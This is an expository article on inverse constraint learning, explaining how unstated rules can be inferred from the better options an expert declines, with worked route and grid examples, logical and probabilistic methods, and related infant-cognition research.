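# Inferring unstated rules from the better options an expert chose not to take

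## What the inference is, and the terms it needs

Constraint learning means inferring an unstated rule from the behaviour of someone who obeys it. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have formalised this reasoning mathematically, but people also use it in daily life. Suppose a driver who knows a town well takes the longer of two roads to work every day. A passenger who has the same map, and knows that the driver wants to arrive early, concludes that the short road is closed. The passenger has not seen a barrier or heard the driver mention a closure, and infers it only because the driver keeps passing over a better option.

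When someone pursuing a known goal declines an available option that would serve the goal better, some rule probably excludes that option. The passenger knows the goal (an early arrival) and the options (both roads, and how long each takes), sees the choice, and infers the rule. A mistake about the goal, the options or the choice undermines the inference. The driver may like the view along the river, may be new to town and not know the short road, or may keep missing the turning.

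"Rule" here covers both legal and physical limits. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes a general-purpose model of driving that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of its engine. Both limits count as constraints. An observer who infers one of them learns that an option was unavailable, but needs other evidence to tell whether the law or the engine was the reason.

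### The vocabulary, on a small map

A van carries goods from a depot to a shop. The trip takes 10 minutes by Market Street and 11 by the ring road. Each trip scores 20 minus the minutes it takes, so Market Street scores 10 and the ring road 9. These two scores come from a worked example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The van's driver is the *expert*, the person or system that the observer watches and assumes to obey the hidden rule. Each recorded trip is a *demonstration*.

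A *trajectory*, written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish: at the depot, turn right, on the ring road, carry on, at the shop. Its *reward* R(ξ) is the total score along the way. Scobee and Sastry write this as R(ξ) = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Values of γ below 1 make later rewards count for less. *Cost* is reward with the sign reversed, so minimising cost is the same as maximising reward. Cost is the more common term in work that grew out of control engineering, and reward in work on learning agents. A *policy* is more general than a trajectory. It gives the probability of each action in every state the van could be in, so it also describes what the driver would do at junctions that no recorded trip has reached.

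A *constraint* forbids some states, actions or trajectories, and C is the set it forbids. In Scobee and Sastry's scheme, C contains pairs of a state and an action, so they can treat several kinds of rule the same way. C could contain every action on Market Street, every left turn in town, or every action on roads with some property, such as a weight limit. If the van has to turn left to enter Market Street, and Market Street has a weight limit, any of these rules would explain the detour.

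Market Street is a *forgone option*, one that satisfies every constraint the observer knows of and scores better than what the expert did, but that the expert did not take. Suppose there is also a lane through the hills that takes 15 minutes. The driver never uses that either, but the observer learns nothing from this, since a driver in a hurry would avoid the lane whether or not a rule forbade it. The observer must compare the expert's choice only with options in the *choice set*, which are those the expert could take and knew about.

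An expert may never break a *hard constraint*, while a *soft constraint* limits only the average or total amount of some harm. Liu and colleagues cover both with one inequality, E[c(ξ)] ≤ ε, in which c(ξ) is the harm done on a trip ξ, E is the average over the trips a policy produces, and ε is the amount of harm allowed. (Papers in this field usually call c a cost too, which is easy to confuse with the cost that the expert minimises.) If each trip down Market Street counts as one unit of harm, ε = 0 means the van must never go there. With ε = 0.1 it may go there on one trip in ten, and the best policy within the rule does so, for an average reward of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. A single recorded trip down Market Street therefore refutes the hard constraint but is consistent with the soft one.

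### How it differs from learning the reward and from copying

Reinforcement learning trains a system to find the policy that earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer has the expert's behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. In constraint learning, also called inverse constraint learning or inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the observer starts from the same behaviour but takes the reward as given and looks for the unstated rule the expert followed.

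Fixing the reward removes a good deal of ambiguity. As Scobee and Sastry point out, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour, and researchers who want to infer rewards must add assumptions to exclude such answers. But fixing the reward requires the observer to know what the expert was after, which is plausible for a van on a delivery round and much less so for a person at home.

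A large enough penalty on Market Street would also keep the van away, but Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, object that once a rule becomes a penalty, an observer can no longer tell whether the expert made a given movement to avoid the penalty or to do better on the original task. Liu and colleagues show how the two differ when conditions change. Suppose one learner concludes that Market Street is forbidden, and another that it carries a penalty of 2 points. For the second learner, Market Street is worth 8 and the ring road 9, so both learners take the ring road, as the driver does. Then roadworks slow the ring road to 13 minutes, which cuts its reward to 7. The first learner stays on the ring road, while the second switches to Market Street because 8 is more than 7. The original trips don't show which learner is right. The second has broken the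 rule if the street is closed, but the first is wasting time if the town only charges a toll there.

Liu and colleagues report that learning a single corrected reward that includes the rule, as the penalty approach does, makes training more stable. They add that an observer could in principle extract the rule from this reward afterwards, but would first need the exact weight of the penalty relative to the original reward, and finding that weight amounts to solving the constrained problem anyway.

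Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, copies the expert's choices without explaining them. The learner fits a function from states to the actions the expert took in them, so it needs neither a reward nor a rule. Liu and colleagues point out that a small error can carry the learner into a state the demonstrations never covered, where it makes a larger error, and so on. Behaviour cloning also transfers badly to a changed environment. For example, a cloned van driver turns right at the depot because the expert did so in the recordings. Those recordings don't help it reach a new delivery on the far side of Market Street.

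The rule, by contrast, still holds on the new delivery, which is the main reason for wanting it. Chou and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that must avoid the scene of an accident whatever trip it is making. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from a kitchen. Someone who asks a friend to make toast or clean the dishes does not add that the plates should not be broken, but would be surprised if they were. A household robot needs that rule for every chore, and its owner is likely to forget to state it because a human helper would not need to be told. Chou and colleagues also value an explicit forbidden region because, in some situations, a person can interpret it more easily than a cost function.

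The two groups disagree on how much of the rule to try to recover. Chou and colleagues try to recover part of the forbidden set, with a guarantee that the part is correct. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems, because they see no clear way to choose between candidate rules that differ only in places the expert never goes. They instead prove that, with enough training, their method yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true rule hardly more than the expert does. That is enough for a robot that will repeat the task it watched. A robot that moves on to a new task may go to the places where the candidate rules differ, so for that case Kim and colleagues have to add further conditions on how varied the demonstrations are.

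### A short history

Scobee and Sastry trace the broader problem of inferring objectives to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which objective a given control law optimises, and to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who brought the question into reinforcement learning in 2000. Attempts to learn constraints go back at least to 2005, and several groups published on the subject in 2017 and 2018. In December 2018, Chou and colleagues contributed a method that looks for one constraint shared across many tasks and works directly from forgone options. Their algorithm generates trajectories that would have met the task's objective better than the demonstration while obeying every known constraint, and infers that each must break the unknown one.

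This left open how to choose among the many rules that fit. In September 2019, Scobee and Sastry proposed choosing the rule under which the expert's behaviour would have been most probable. Their method worked on problems with a finite list of states and actions, and they tested it in simulation and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended their formulation to continuous states and actions, where nobody can list the forbidden cases one by one. It instead uses a neural network to estimate how likely each action is to be allowed in each state.

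Liu and colleagues first posted their survey of the field in September 2024 and published the final version in 2025. It lists eighteen methods, including some for environments with randomness, for small sets of demonstrations and for several experts acting at once. They place the work of Chou and colleagues in a related tradition, inverse optimal control, which relies on a known or estimated model of how the system moves. The methods descended from Scobee and Sastry can also work without such a model, by learning through trial and error.

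### One-year-olds and the hidden obstacle

Psychologists had described the same inference in infants some years earlier. Gergely Csibra, Szilvia Bíró, Orsolya Koós and György Gergely published the main experiment in 2003, and Gergely describes the design in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*. Twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched an animation in which a small circle approached a large one and jumped on the way, while a screen hid the area beneath the jump. Then the screen lifted, revealing an obstacle in some displays and nothing in others. The infants looked longer when there was nothing. The researchers took this as surprise, and concluded that the infants had assumed an obstacle because the jump made no sense without one. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern, according to *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021), a student thesis that reviews this literature.

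The follow-up studies support the general idea better than this particular result, because the unseen element in them was a goal and not an obstacle. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-Month-Old Infants Represent Probable Endings of Motion Events*, replicated a companion experiment in which the goal of a chase was hidden. Infants looked for 14.6 seconds on average when the chaser went past its target and for 11.0 seconds when it caught up. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, and Wagner and Carey called the ability fragile. Southgate and Csibra, in *Inferring the Outcome of an Ongoing Novel Action at 13 Months*, noted that infants in both chase experiments saw each ending several times, so they could have worked out what made sense after the first showing. With a single showing, 13-month-olds still looked longer at the ending that did not fit a chase (14.9 seconds against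 8.4).

Wik's meta-analysis of 15 papers and 1,020 infants covers the broader expectation that agents act efficiently. It finds a modest effect of 0.43 standard deviations, with signs that journals favoured positive results. Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) found that one-year-olds also expect an agent to keep the danger of its actions low. Their experiments, reported in *Dangerous Ground*, include a preregistered replication. All of this work measures expectations indirectly, through looking time. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) conclude from a preregistered meta-analysis that what looks new and what is new in meaning each independently affect how long infants look.

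The evidence from adults is clearer. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), a test for machines, includes animated versions of the hidden-obstacle scene. An empty space might be surprising in itself, so in some videos the screen falls to reveal a wall that doesn't justify the detour because it is too low or has a doorway in it. Individual adults rated the unjustified detour as more surprising in 94% of comparisons of this kind.

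Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, explain the infant results in terms of three elements: the action, the goal and the constraints of the situation. An observer who knows two of them can work out the third by assuming that the agent acts efficiently. Inferring the constraint from the action and the goal is constraint learning, and inferring the goal from the action and the constraint is close to inverse reinforcement learning. The inference is harder when both the goal and the constraint are uncertain. In another experiment, which Csibra and Gergely presented as a conference poster in 1998, one group of infants watched a rectangle squeeze through a narrow gap although an easier way round was open. When the rectangle later had a choice between a narrow gap and a wider one further away, these infants looked longer if it took the wider one, as though they now expected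 it to squeeze through the narrow one. Gergely offers two explanations and does not decide between them. The infants may have thought that the rectangle preferred short or narrow routes, or that something they had not noticed made the easier way a bad one. A method that takes the reward as known rules out the first explanation before any behaviour is observed.

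## The logical form of the inference

The step from a forgone option to a rule is a proof by contradiction. The van driver uses the ring road, which scores 9, when Market Street would score 10. Suppose that Market Street breaks no rule. Then a driver who always picks the best lawful route would have scored at least 10. This driver scored 9, so the supposition is false and Market Street breaks some rule. If the observer has already checked that it breaks no known rule, the rule it breaks must be unstated.

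Let ξ* be the demonstration and ξ another trajectory that satisfies all the known constraints. If R(ξ) > R(ξ*), then at least one step of ξ lies in the forbidden set C.

The option the expert passed up must be strictly better than the one they chose. If both routes scored 9, the driver could have chosen either one without any rule against the other. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the argument from single trajectories to policies, so that any policy with a higher reward than the expert's must break a constraint. The paper also treats a policy with the same reward as the expert's as breaking a constraint if its path does not overlap with the expert's. This further assumes that an expert with several equally good permitted routes would show all of them.

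If the constraint is soft and some action would earn more than the expert's, the expert must instead have already used up the whole allowance of harm, according to the same paper. Suppose the driver is optimal and goes down Market Street on one trip in twenty. If the town allowed one trip in ten, the driver could score more by going there more often, so the allowance must be one in twenty.

### The premises

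The proof for a hard constraint needs five things to be true:

1. The reward in the observer's calculation is the one the expert is pursuing.
2. The option was in the choice set, so the expert could take it and knew about it.
3. The observer correctly predicts what each action would lead to.
4. The expert picks the best of all the lawful options.
5. The observer has checked the option against every rule already known.

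*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) specifies that the reward must not already include a penalty for breaking the hidden rule. If it did, Market Street would no longer look better than the ring road, and the observer would have no forgone option to reason from.

They also assume that every demonstration obeys all the rules, known and unknown. The proof by contradiction requires only that no lawful option is better than what the expert did. The observer needs the assumption that demonstrations obey every rule to also infer that the places the expert went are allowed.

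Uncertainty about an expert's goal can make it impossible to infer a rule from the expert's choices. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) gives an example in which paths bend around a box-shaped obstacle. When every candidate cost function penalises long paths, the method recovers the box exactly, even with 20 unknown weights in the cost function. In a second case, the cost function has only two unknown weights, but they can be negative, so the demonstrator might want a long path. The method then cannot establish that any place is forbidden, because someone who likes long paths would make the detour without an obstacle. Whether any candidate goal would explain the detour by itself therefore matters much more than the number of unknown weights.

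The premise about prediction fails if, for example, the map omits the traffic on Market Street and the trip really takes 12 minutes. In that case, the driver avoided the street only to save time. If the observer forgot about a height limit on Market Street, taking that street would break a rule, but one that was already known.

Optimality is a strong assumption because the expert's choice has to beat every lawful alternative, including ones that look nothing like it. A driver who only tries small variations on a familiar route might never compare it with Market Street. Chou and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect nearly perfect demonstrations from people, so their 2020 method assumes only that no small lawful change would improve the path. This weaker assumption lets the learner infer less. In another of their examples, the learner can be certain that part of a box is forbidden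 if the demonstrated paths are the shortest lawful ones overall. If each path is only shorter than similar lawful paths, a barrier as thin as a line, touching the path at its middle point, would explain the bend equally well, so the learner cannot be certain that any area is forbidden.

### Why a short-term gain proves nothing

The van's trips are short enough to compare in full. For a robot that takes a thousand steps, it is easier to change a few of them and see whether the result is better. This is risky because an option can do well at first and badly later.

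Suppose a courier earns 10 points in the next hour and 30 over the rest of the day, for a total of 40. A different set of calls would earn 14 in the next hour but leave the van across the river, where the courier could earn at most 22 more without breaking a rule. That alternative totals only 36, so the courier has reason to turn it down even if no rule forbids it. But if the courier could lawfully earn 28 across the river, the alternative would total 42, and something in that first hour would have to be forbidden.

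Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, prove a general version of this as their Lemma 1. They start the alternative from a state s₀ that the expert passed through, let it run for H steps, and score it as

J = Σ γʰ R(sₕ, aₕ) + γᴴ V*(s_H),

where the sum runs from h = 0 to H − 1. V*(s_H) is the most that anyone could lawfully earn from the final state in the time that remains. If there is no lawful way to continue, V* is minus infinity. The lemma states that if J is higher for the alternative than for the expert's own H steps, the alternative breaks the rule in at least one of its H steps.

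The proof begins with the expert's own J, which equals what the expert went on to earn, because the rest of an optimal trajectory is optimal from any point along it. If a better lawful ending existed, the expert would have switched to it.

Suppose the alternative does not break the rule during its H steps. If it has no lawful continuation, its score is minus infinity and cannot be higher than the expert's. If it has one, joining the H steps to the best such continuation gives a lawful trajectory that starts where the expert was and earns more than the expert did. If the expert is optimal, no such trajectory exists, so the alternative must have broken the rule somewhere in those H steps.

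The inference works only if the continuation is lawful. If the courier could earn 28 across the river only by using a forbidden street in the afternoon, the gain would come from the afternoon's breach, and the morning might be legal. This requirement makes the inference circular, because V* depends on the rule that the observer is trying to find. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating V* from what the expert went on to earn in the demonstrations, which are lawful by assumption. The estimate is less reliable in states unlike any the expert visited, and an alternative may well lead to such a state. If the estimate there is too high, the observer may blame steps that were allowed, whereas an estimate that is too low only causes the observer to overlook a breach.

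Zhang and colleagues call the lemma's assumptions sufficient conditions and do not expect them to hold exactly. They use the comparison as a filter. In their tests on simulated robots, 92% to 100% of the runs it selected broke the hidden rule.

### From forgone options to a map of forbidden cells

A single forgone option shows that at least one of its steps is forbidden, but usually not which one. The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues combines many forgone options with the demonstrations to narrow down which steps are forbidden. It requires the cost function, a model of how the system moves, the limits on its controls, and the start and goal of each task.

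The method first collects forgone trajectories, which have the same start and goal as a demonstration but are better by the expert's objective. A continuous space contains infinitely many of these, so the method samples them at random using hit-and-run, which treats a whole trajectory as one point in a high-dimensional space. Starting from the demonstration, the algorithm picks a random direction and finds how far it can move that way while the trajectory stays physically possible and better than the demonstration. It moves to a random point within that range, then repeats the process from there. In the long run, this samples all such trajectories evenly.

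Chou and colleagues describe finding trajectories better than the expert's as the hardest part of the problem, because it is itself a planning task. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) reports that 300,000 trajectories took about 11.5 minutes for a simple moving point, while 10,000 took two hours for a car with a limited turning circle.

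The method then divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a number O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. Each trajectory becomes a condition on these numbers:

- for every demonstration, the sum of O(z) over the cells it crosses equals 0;
- for every cheaper forgone trajectory, the sum of O(z) over the cells it crosses is at least 1.

Finding zeros and ones that meet all the conditions is an integer program, a standard problem for which software exists. In the van example, the depot, the ring road, Market Street and the shop are one cell each. The demonstration crosses the depot, the ring road and the shop, so all three get 0. The forgone trip crosses the depot, Market Street and the shop, and its sum must be at least 1. Since the depot and the shop are both 0, Market Street must be 1.

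The answer is this clear only because the forgone trip crosses a single cell that the driver never used. A typical sampled trajectory crosses many such cells. If it has ten points in ten different cells, and only the start and end are known to be allowed, any of the other eight could be forbidden. The trajectory rules out only the candidate sets in which all eight are allowed, which is one in 256.

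Chou and colleagues therefore also sample trajectories that change only a small part of a demonstration. Suppose someone walks around the corner of a lawn, though moving just one point of the path onto the grass would have made it shorter. The walker has shown that every other point is allowed, so the new point must be the forbidden one. This single trajectory can rule out half of the remaining candidate sets. The inference requires that lowering the cost of one piece always lowers the cost of the whole path, as it does when the total cost is the sum of the costs of the steps. The moved point must also be within one step of allowed ground, so this approach reveals the edge of a forbidden region much better than its interior.

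### A worked grid

Chou and colleagues illustrate the gain on a 5-by-5 grid. A traveller can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells and wants the shortest path from a start to a goal that avoids a U-shaped region unknown to the observer. Each of the 25 cells could be allowed or forbidden, so there are initially 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets, or about 33.5 million. The grid is small enough to list every path shorter than the demonstrated one instead of sampling. The table gives the number of sets that remain consistent with the evidence.

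| Demonstrations seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the demonstrations only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Adding cheaper forgone paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The numbers in the first row are all powers of two because each cell the traveller visited must be allowed, while each unvisited cell could be allowed or forbidden. After four demonstrations, 256 (2⁸) possible sets of forbidden cells remain, so the traveller never visited eight of the cells. One of these sets is the empty set, in which nothing is forbidden. Demonstrations alone can never exclude it, since lawful behaviour is always consistent with there being no rule.

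The forgone paths do exclude it, and they leave only three sets. One of these contains all eight unvisited cells. It cannot be ruled out, because no demonstration crosses those cells and every better path crosses at least one of them. Liu and colleagues note that, across the field, forbidding everything the expert did not visit is always a trivial solution.

The other two sets each leave out a different one of the eight cells, labeled a and b here. The remaining six are forbidden in all three sets. The observer knows that at least one of a and b is forbidden but cannot tell which, or whether both are. More forgone paths would not help, because no task on this grid has a better path that crosses only one of them.

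The six forbidden cells and the doubt about a and b stay the same after the second demonstration. Each later demonstration divides the numbers in both rows of the table by four, because it shows that two more cells are allowed. The forgone paths had given no information about these cells.

### Which cells are certain

When several sets of forbidden cells fit the evidence, an integer program may return any one of them. It could return the trivial solution, so a cell it marks as forbidden may well be allowed. Chou and colleagues count a cell as certainly forbidden only if it belongs to every set that fits the evidence.

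Listing all the consistent sets can take too long, so a quicker test is to run the program again for each unvisited cell with the added condition that the cell is allowed. If no solution exists, the cell must be forbidden. If one does, the cell's status remains open. On the 5 by 5 grid this takes eight runs. Six of them have no solution, so those six cells must be forbidden. The other two cells, a and b, remain open because the program finds one solution in which a is allowed and b is forbidden, and another in which the reverse holds.

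These cells can be trusted because of another short proof by contradiction, which Chou and colleagues set out in 2020 for a related method. If the premises are true, the real forbidden set meets every condition in the program, so it is one of the solutions. A cell that is forbidden in every solution is therefore forbidden in the real one. Where the solutions disagree about a cell, the evidence cannot determine whether it is forbidden.

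The inference depends on the true forbidden set being among the candidates. A grid, for example, cannot represent a boundary that runs through a cell. Chou and colleagues (2019) prove that when a system moves in discrete steps and each cell is either wholly allowed or wholly forbidden, every cell inferred to be certainly forbidden is in fact forbidden. If some cells are only partly forbidden, the region inferred to be certainly forbidden may extend beyond the true one by at most the radius of the largest cell.

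An observer who knows the general shape of the rule can be certain of more. Suppose the observer knows that a single unbroken stretch of a long road is closed. Drivers have used the road at kilometres 2 and 8, and a forgone route would have used it only at kilometres 4 and 5. The closure must include kilometre 4 or 5 and cannot reach past 2 or 8, so the road is open before kilometre 2 and after kilometre 8, even where nobody has driven. The grid method can never show that an unvisited place is open, because it treats each cell independently. But if there are two closures, the observer's conclusion may be wrong.

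Another way to choose among the consistent sets is to prefer a plausible one, such as one where neighbouring cells tend to be alike. In a larger test with a U-shaped obstacle, this preference produced a map with no errors. But Chou and colleagues give no guarantee for maps made this way, and the method could infer the wrong rule if the real one has a scattered or irregular shape.

Sometimes no set of forbidden cells fits the evidence, as when a later demonstration crosses every cell of a path that the observer had marked as containing a forbidden one. At least one premise must then be false, or the grid must be too coarse. The 2018 method resolves such conflicts by keeping the demonstration and discarding the forgone path. The 2019 version can instead search for the set that leaves the fewest forgone paths unexplained. If the expert may exceed the lowest possible cost by a fraction δ, the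 observer can avoid some false alarms by counting only paths whose cost is lower by more than that margin.

However, a false premise does not always produce a conflict. If the van driver does not know about Market Street, every trip on the ring road is consistent with Market Street being closed, and the program will classify an open street as certainly forbidden.

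## The probabilistic form of the inference

The proof by contradiction works only if the expert always picks the best lawful option, and real drivers do not. A driver might occasionally take the ring road for no particular reason, and a single such trip would "prove" that Market Street is closed. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by looking for the rule that makes the behaviour most probable, so an occasional lapse is only weak evidence.

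### A model of an imperfect expert

Their method needs a probability for every trajectory the expert could take, including the poor ones. Scobee and Sastry use a formula that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 for inferring rewards:

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all available trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly reward influences choices. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally probable, and as β grows, the probability of the best trajectory approaches 1. When β = 1, each extra point of reward makes a trajectory e times as probable.

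The meaning of a given β depends on the units of the reward. If an observer scored the van's trips in seconds instead of minutes and left β at 1, the formula would describe a driver who practically never takes a route a minute slower. Scobee and Sastry assume that the known reward already has the right scale, so they drop β from their equations.

The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. An expert's record fixes certain averages, such as the mean length of a trip, but many probability distributions share those averages. The principle is to choose the most random of them, so that the observer assumes no pattern beyond those averages. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later version of this approach is nearly equivalent to a family of models that economists use to estimate preferences from choices. Recent work on constraints,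 including *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), still uses the formula.

A rule removes every trajectory that breaks it from the sum Z, which raises the probabilities of the remaining trajectories by the same factor. The rewards don't change. Suppose the van's driver has three routes: Market Street, worth 10; the ring road, worth 9; and a canal road that takes 14 minutes and is worth 6. With β = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

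| Rule in force | Market Street | Ring road | Canal road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| No canal road | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| No Market Street | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The driver takes the ring road, a choice that has a probability of only 0.27 with no rule and 0.95 with a ban on Market Street. Adding a ban on the canal road raises the probability to 1, but a ban on the canal road alone hardly changes it from 0.27.

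### The best rule removes the most expected behaviour

The calculation extends to any number of trips. If the expert makes N trips independently and none of them breaks the rule C, their joint probability is

P(D | C) = [exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξ_N))] / Z(C)ᴺ,

where D is the set of demonstrations and Z(C) is the sum over only those trajectories that obey C. If any of the trips breaks C, the probability is 0. The top of the fraction depends only on the trips and their rewards, so it is the same for every rule. Among the rules that no demonstration breaks, the one with the smallest Z(C) therefore makes the behaviour most probable.

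Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) express this in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* through Φ, the probability that an expert who was not subject to C would break it. The rule removes that share of the original sum, so Z(C) = Z × (1 − Φ), and Z(C) is smallest when Φ is largest. The best rule forbids as much as possible of what the observer would otherwise have expected, without forbidding anything the expert did. In the example, Φ is 0.72 for Market Street and 0.013 for the canal road.

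The rule that makes the behaviour most probable is also the most probable rule only if all candidates were equally probable beforehand, as Scobee and Sastry assume. Their method also requires every demonstration to obey the rule. It allows for poor choices among lawful routes, but if even one trip in a thousand goes down Market Street, a ban on that street gets a probability of 0. The method may then infer a less restrictive rule.

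### Why likelihood alone forbids too much

The strength of the evidence is easiest to calculate for a choice between two options. The expert takes one worth r and leaves another worth r + Δ, so Δ is the forgone gain. Without a rule, the probability of this choice is

exp(βr) / [exp(βr) + exp(β(r + Δ))] = 1 / [1 + exp(βΔ)].

If a rule forbids the other option, the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the choice is with the rule than without it, is therefore

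1 + exp(βΔ).

With β = 1, a forgone gain of 1 point gives a ratio of 3.7, and a gain of 3 points gives 21. If the trips are independent, the ratios multiply, so a driver who passes over a 1-point gain ten times produces a ratio of about 500,000.

Whether trips are independent depends partly on what the randomness in the model represents. Liu and colleagues connect it with bounded rationality, the idea that people settle for a satisfactory choice instead of finding the best one. For Stocking and colleagues, it represents the observer's uncertainty about the expert's reward. If the randomness comes from bounded rationality, a driver might well lapse on one day and not the next. But if it represents the observer's uncertainty, the driver may like the river without the observer knowing. That preference is the same every morning, so ten trips may be little better as evidence than one.

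As β grows without limit, the ratio for any positive Δ goes to infinity, which recovers the proof by contradiction. For an equally good option that the expert did not take, the ratio is 2 at any β, and for a worse option it is between 1 and 2. For example, the 15-minute lane through the hills is worth 5 and the ring road is worth 9, which gives a ratio of 1.018. An imperfect driver would occasionally take the lane, so its absence from the record is very slight evidence that a rule forbids it.

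The ratio is never below 1, so every option the expert leaves alone counts in favour of a ban on it, however poor the option. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the observer can choose any rule at all, the best-scoring one forbids every combination of state and action missing from the demonstrations. This trivial solution also fit the evidence in the logical version of the inference, but that version did not rank it above the other rules that fit.

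Candidate rules that forbid a larger region have a similar advantage. Stocking and colleagues warn that such rules can "explain away" more of the expert's imperfection, and they recommend comparing regions of equal size.

### Adding one ban at a time

Scobee and Sastry avoid the trivial solution by building the rule from small bans and stopping early. Each ban covers a single state, a single action, or a single feature, such as a weight limit. Their algorithm starts with no bans and repeats these steps:

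1. Calculate how an imperfect expert would behave under the bans chosen so far, and find the share of trajectories that each remaining ban would remove.
2. Discard any ban that a demonstration breaks.
3. Take the ban that would remove the largest share.
4. Add it if it improves the fit by more than a set threshold, and otherwise stop.

The share in the first step is a share of trajectories, not visits. A trajectory that crosses a cell five times counts once, because a ban on the cell removes that trajectory only once.

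Choosing the best ban at each step does not always produce the best combination. Finding that combination is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which has no known fast exact method. But Scobee and Sastry use a known result on that problem to prove that, after i rounds, their bans remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i bans would remove. This bound is 75% after two rounds and never falls below 63%.

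Scobee and Sastry measure fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the demonstrations. They prefer it to the joint probability of the demonstrations, which shrinks as the number of trips grows even if all the trips are the same. In the three-route example, where every recorded trip takes the ring road, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the ring road's probability, which starts at 1.33. Banning Market Street reduces it to 0.05, an improvement of 1.28. Also banning the canal road would reduce it to 0, but that improvement of 0.05 is below their threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm would forbid Market Street and stop.

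The divergence ignores the number of trips, so it can discard real evidence. Suppose the driver made a thousand trips, all on the ring road. With only Market Street closed, the model predicts about 47 trips on the canal road, so seeing none would be strong evidence that the canal road is closed too. But adding the second ban still improves the fit by 0.05, and the algorithm still rejects it. The rejection is sensible if the observer doubts the value of β, because at β = 3 the model would predict only about one canal trip in 8,000.

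Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, using 100 demonstrations of travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The algorithm selected six bans, first on a feature, then on an action, then on four cells, and all six belonged to the true rule. It missed others, including a ban on diagonal moves up and to the left. A traveller heading right would hardly ever make such a move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban. In further runs, false bans increased with lower thresholds and decreased with more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred rules could fit the behaviour closely while including many false bans.

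### Penalties and prior beliefs

Another remedy is to penalise each ban. In Liu and colleagues' version, the observer maximises log Φ − α|C|, where Φ is the removed probability, |C| is the size of the forbidden set and α is the penalty per unit of size. If each closed road counts as one unit, adding the canal road to the ban on Market Street raises log Φ by 0.018, so any α above 0.018 keeps the canal road out of the set. Neural versions of the method instead use a sparsity penalty, which increases with how strongly the learned rule forbids typical trajectories.

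A charge for size works like a prior belief that most things are allowed. Stocking and colleagues state the prior explicitly for a simple case, in which there is at most one hidden rule and, if there is one, it is the candidate that the method ranked first. Let p be the probability of the rule before the observer sees any demonstrations. After N independent demonstrations that do not break it, Bayes' rule gives

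P(rule | N demonstrations) = p / [p + (1 − Φ)ᴺ(1 − p)].

The paper's formula has a minus sign in the denominator where Bayes' rule requires a plus. Suppose the observer initially gives Market Street a 1% chance of being closed. One trip on the ring road raises this to 3.5%, and five trips raise it to 86%. If the observer instead considers whether the canal road is closed, also starting at 1%, five trips raise the probability only to 1.1%. Stocking and colleagues note that without their simplifying assumption, calculating the probabilities of all possible rules quickly becomes impractical.

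Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, approximate those probabilities by sampling. Their method draws many candidate sets of forbidden states and keeps them in proportion to how probable they are given the demonstrations. This gives a probability distribution over rules instead of a single best rule.

This helps even when the prior favours no rule. Suppose the four rows of the table are equally probable before the trip, so each road has a 50% chance of being closed. After one trip on the ring road, that chance is 79% for Market Street and 51% for the canal road. The most probable row still has both roads closed, but reporting only that row would hide that the trip provided almost no evidence about the canal road.

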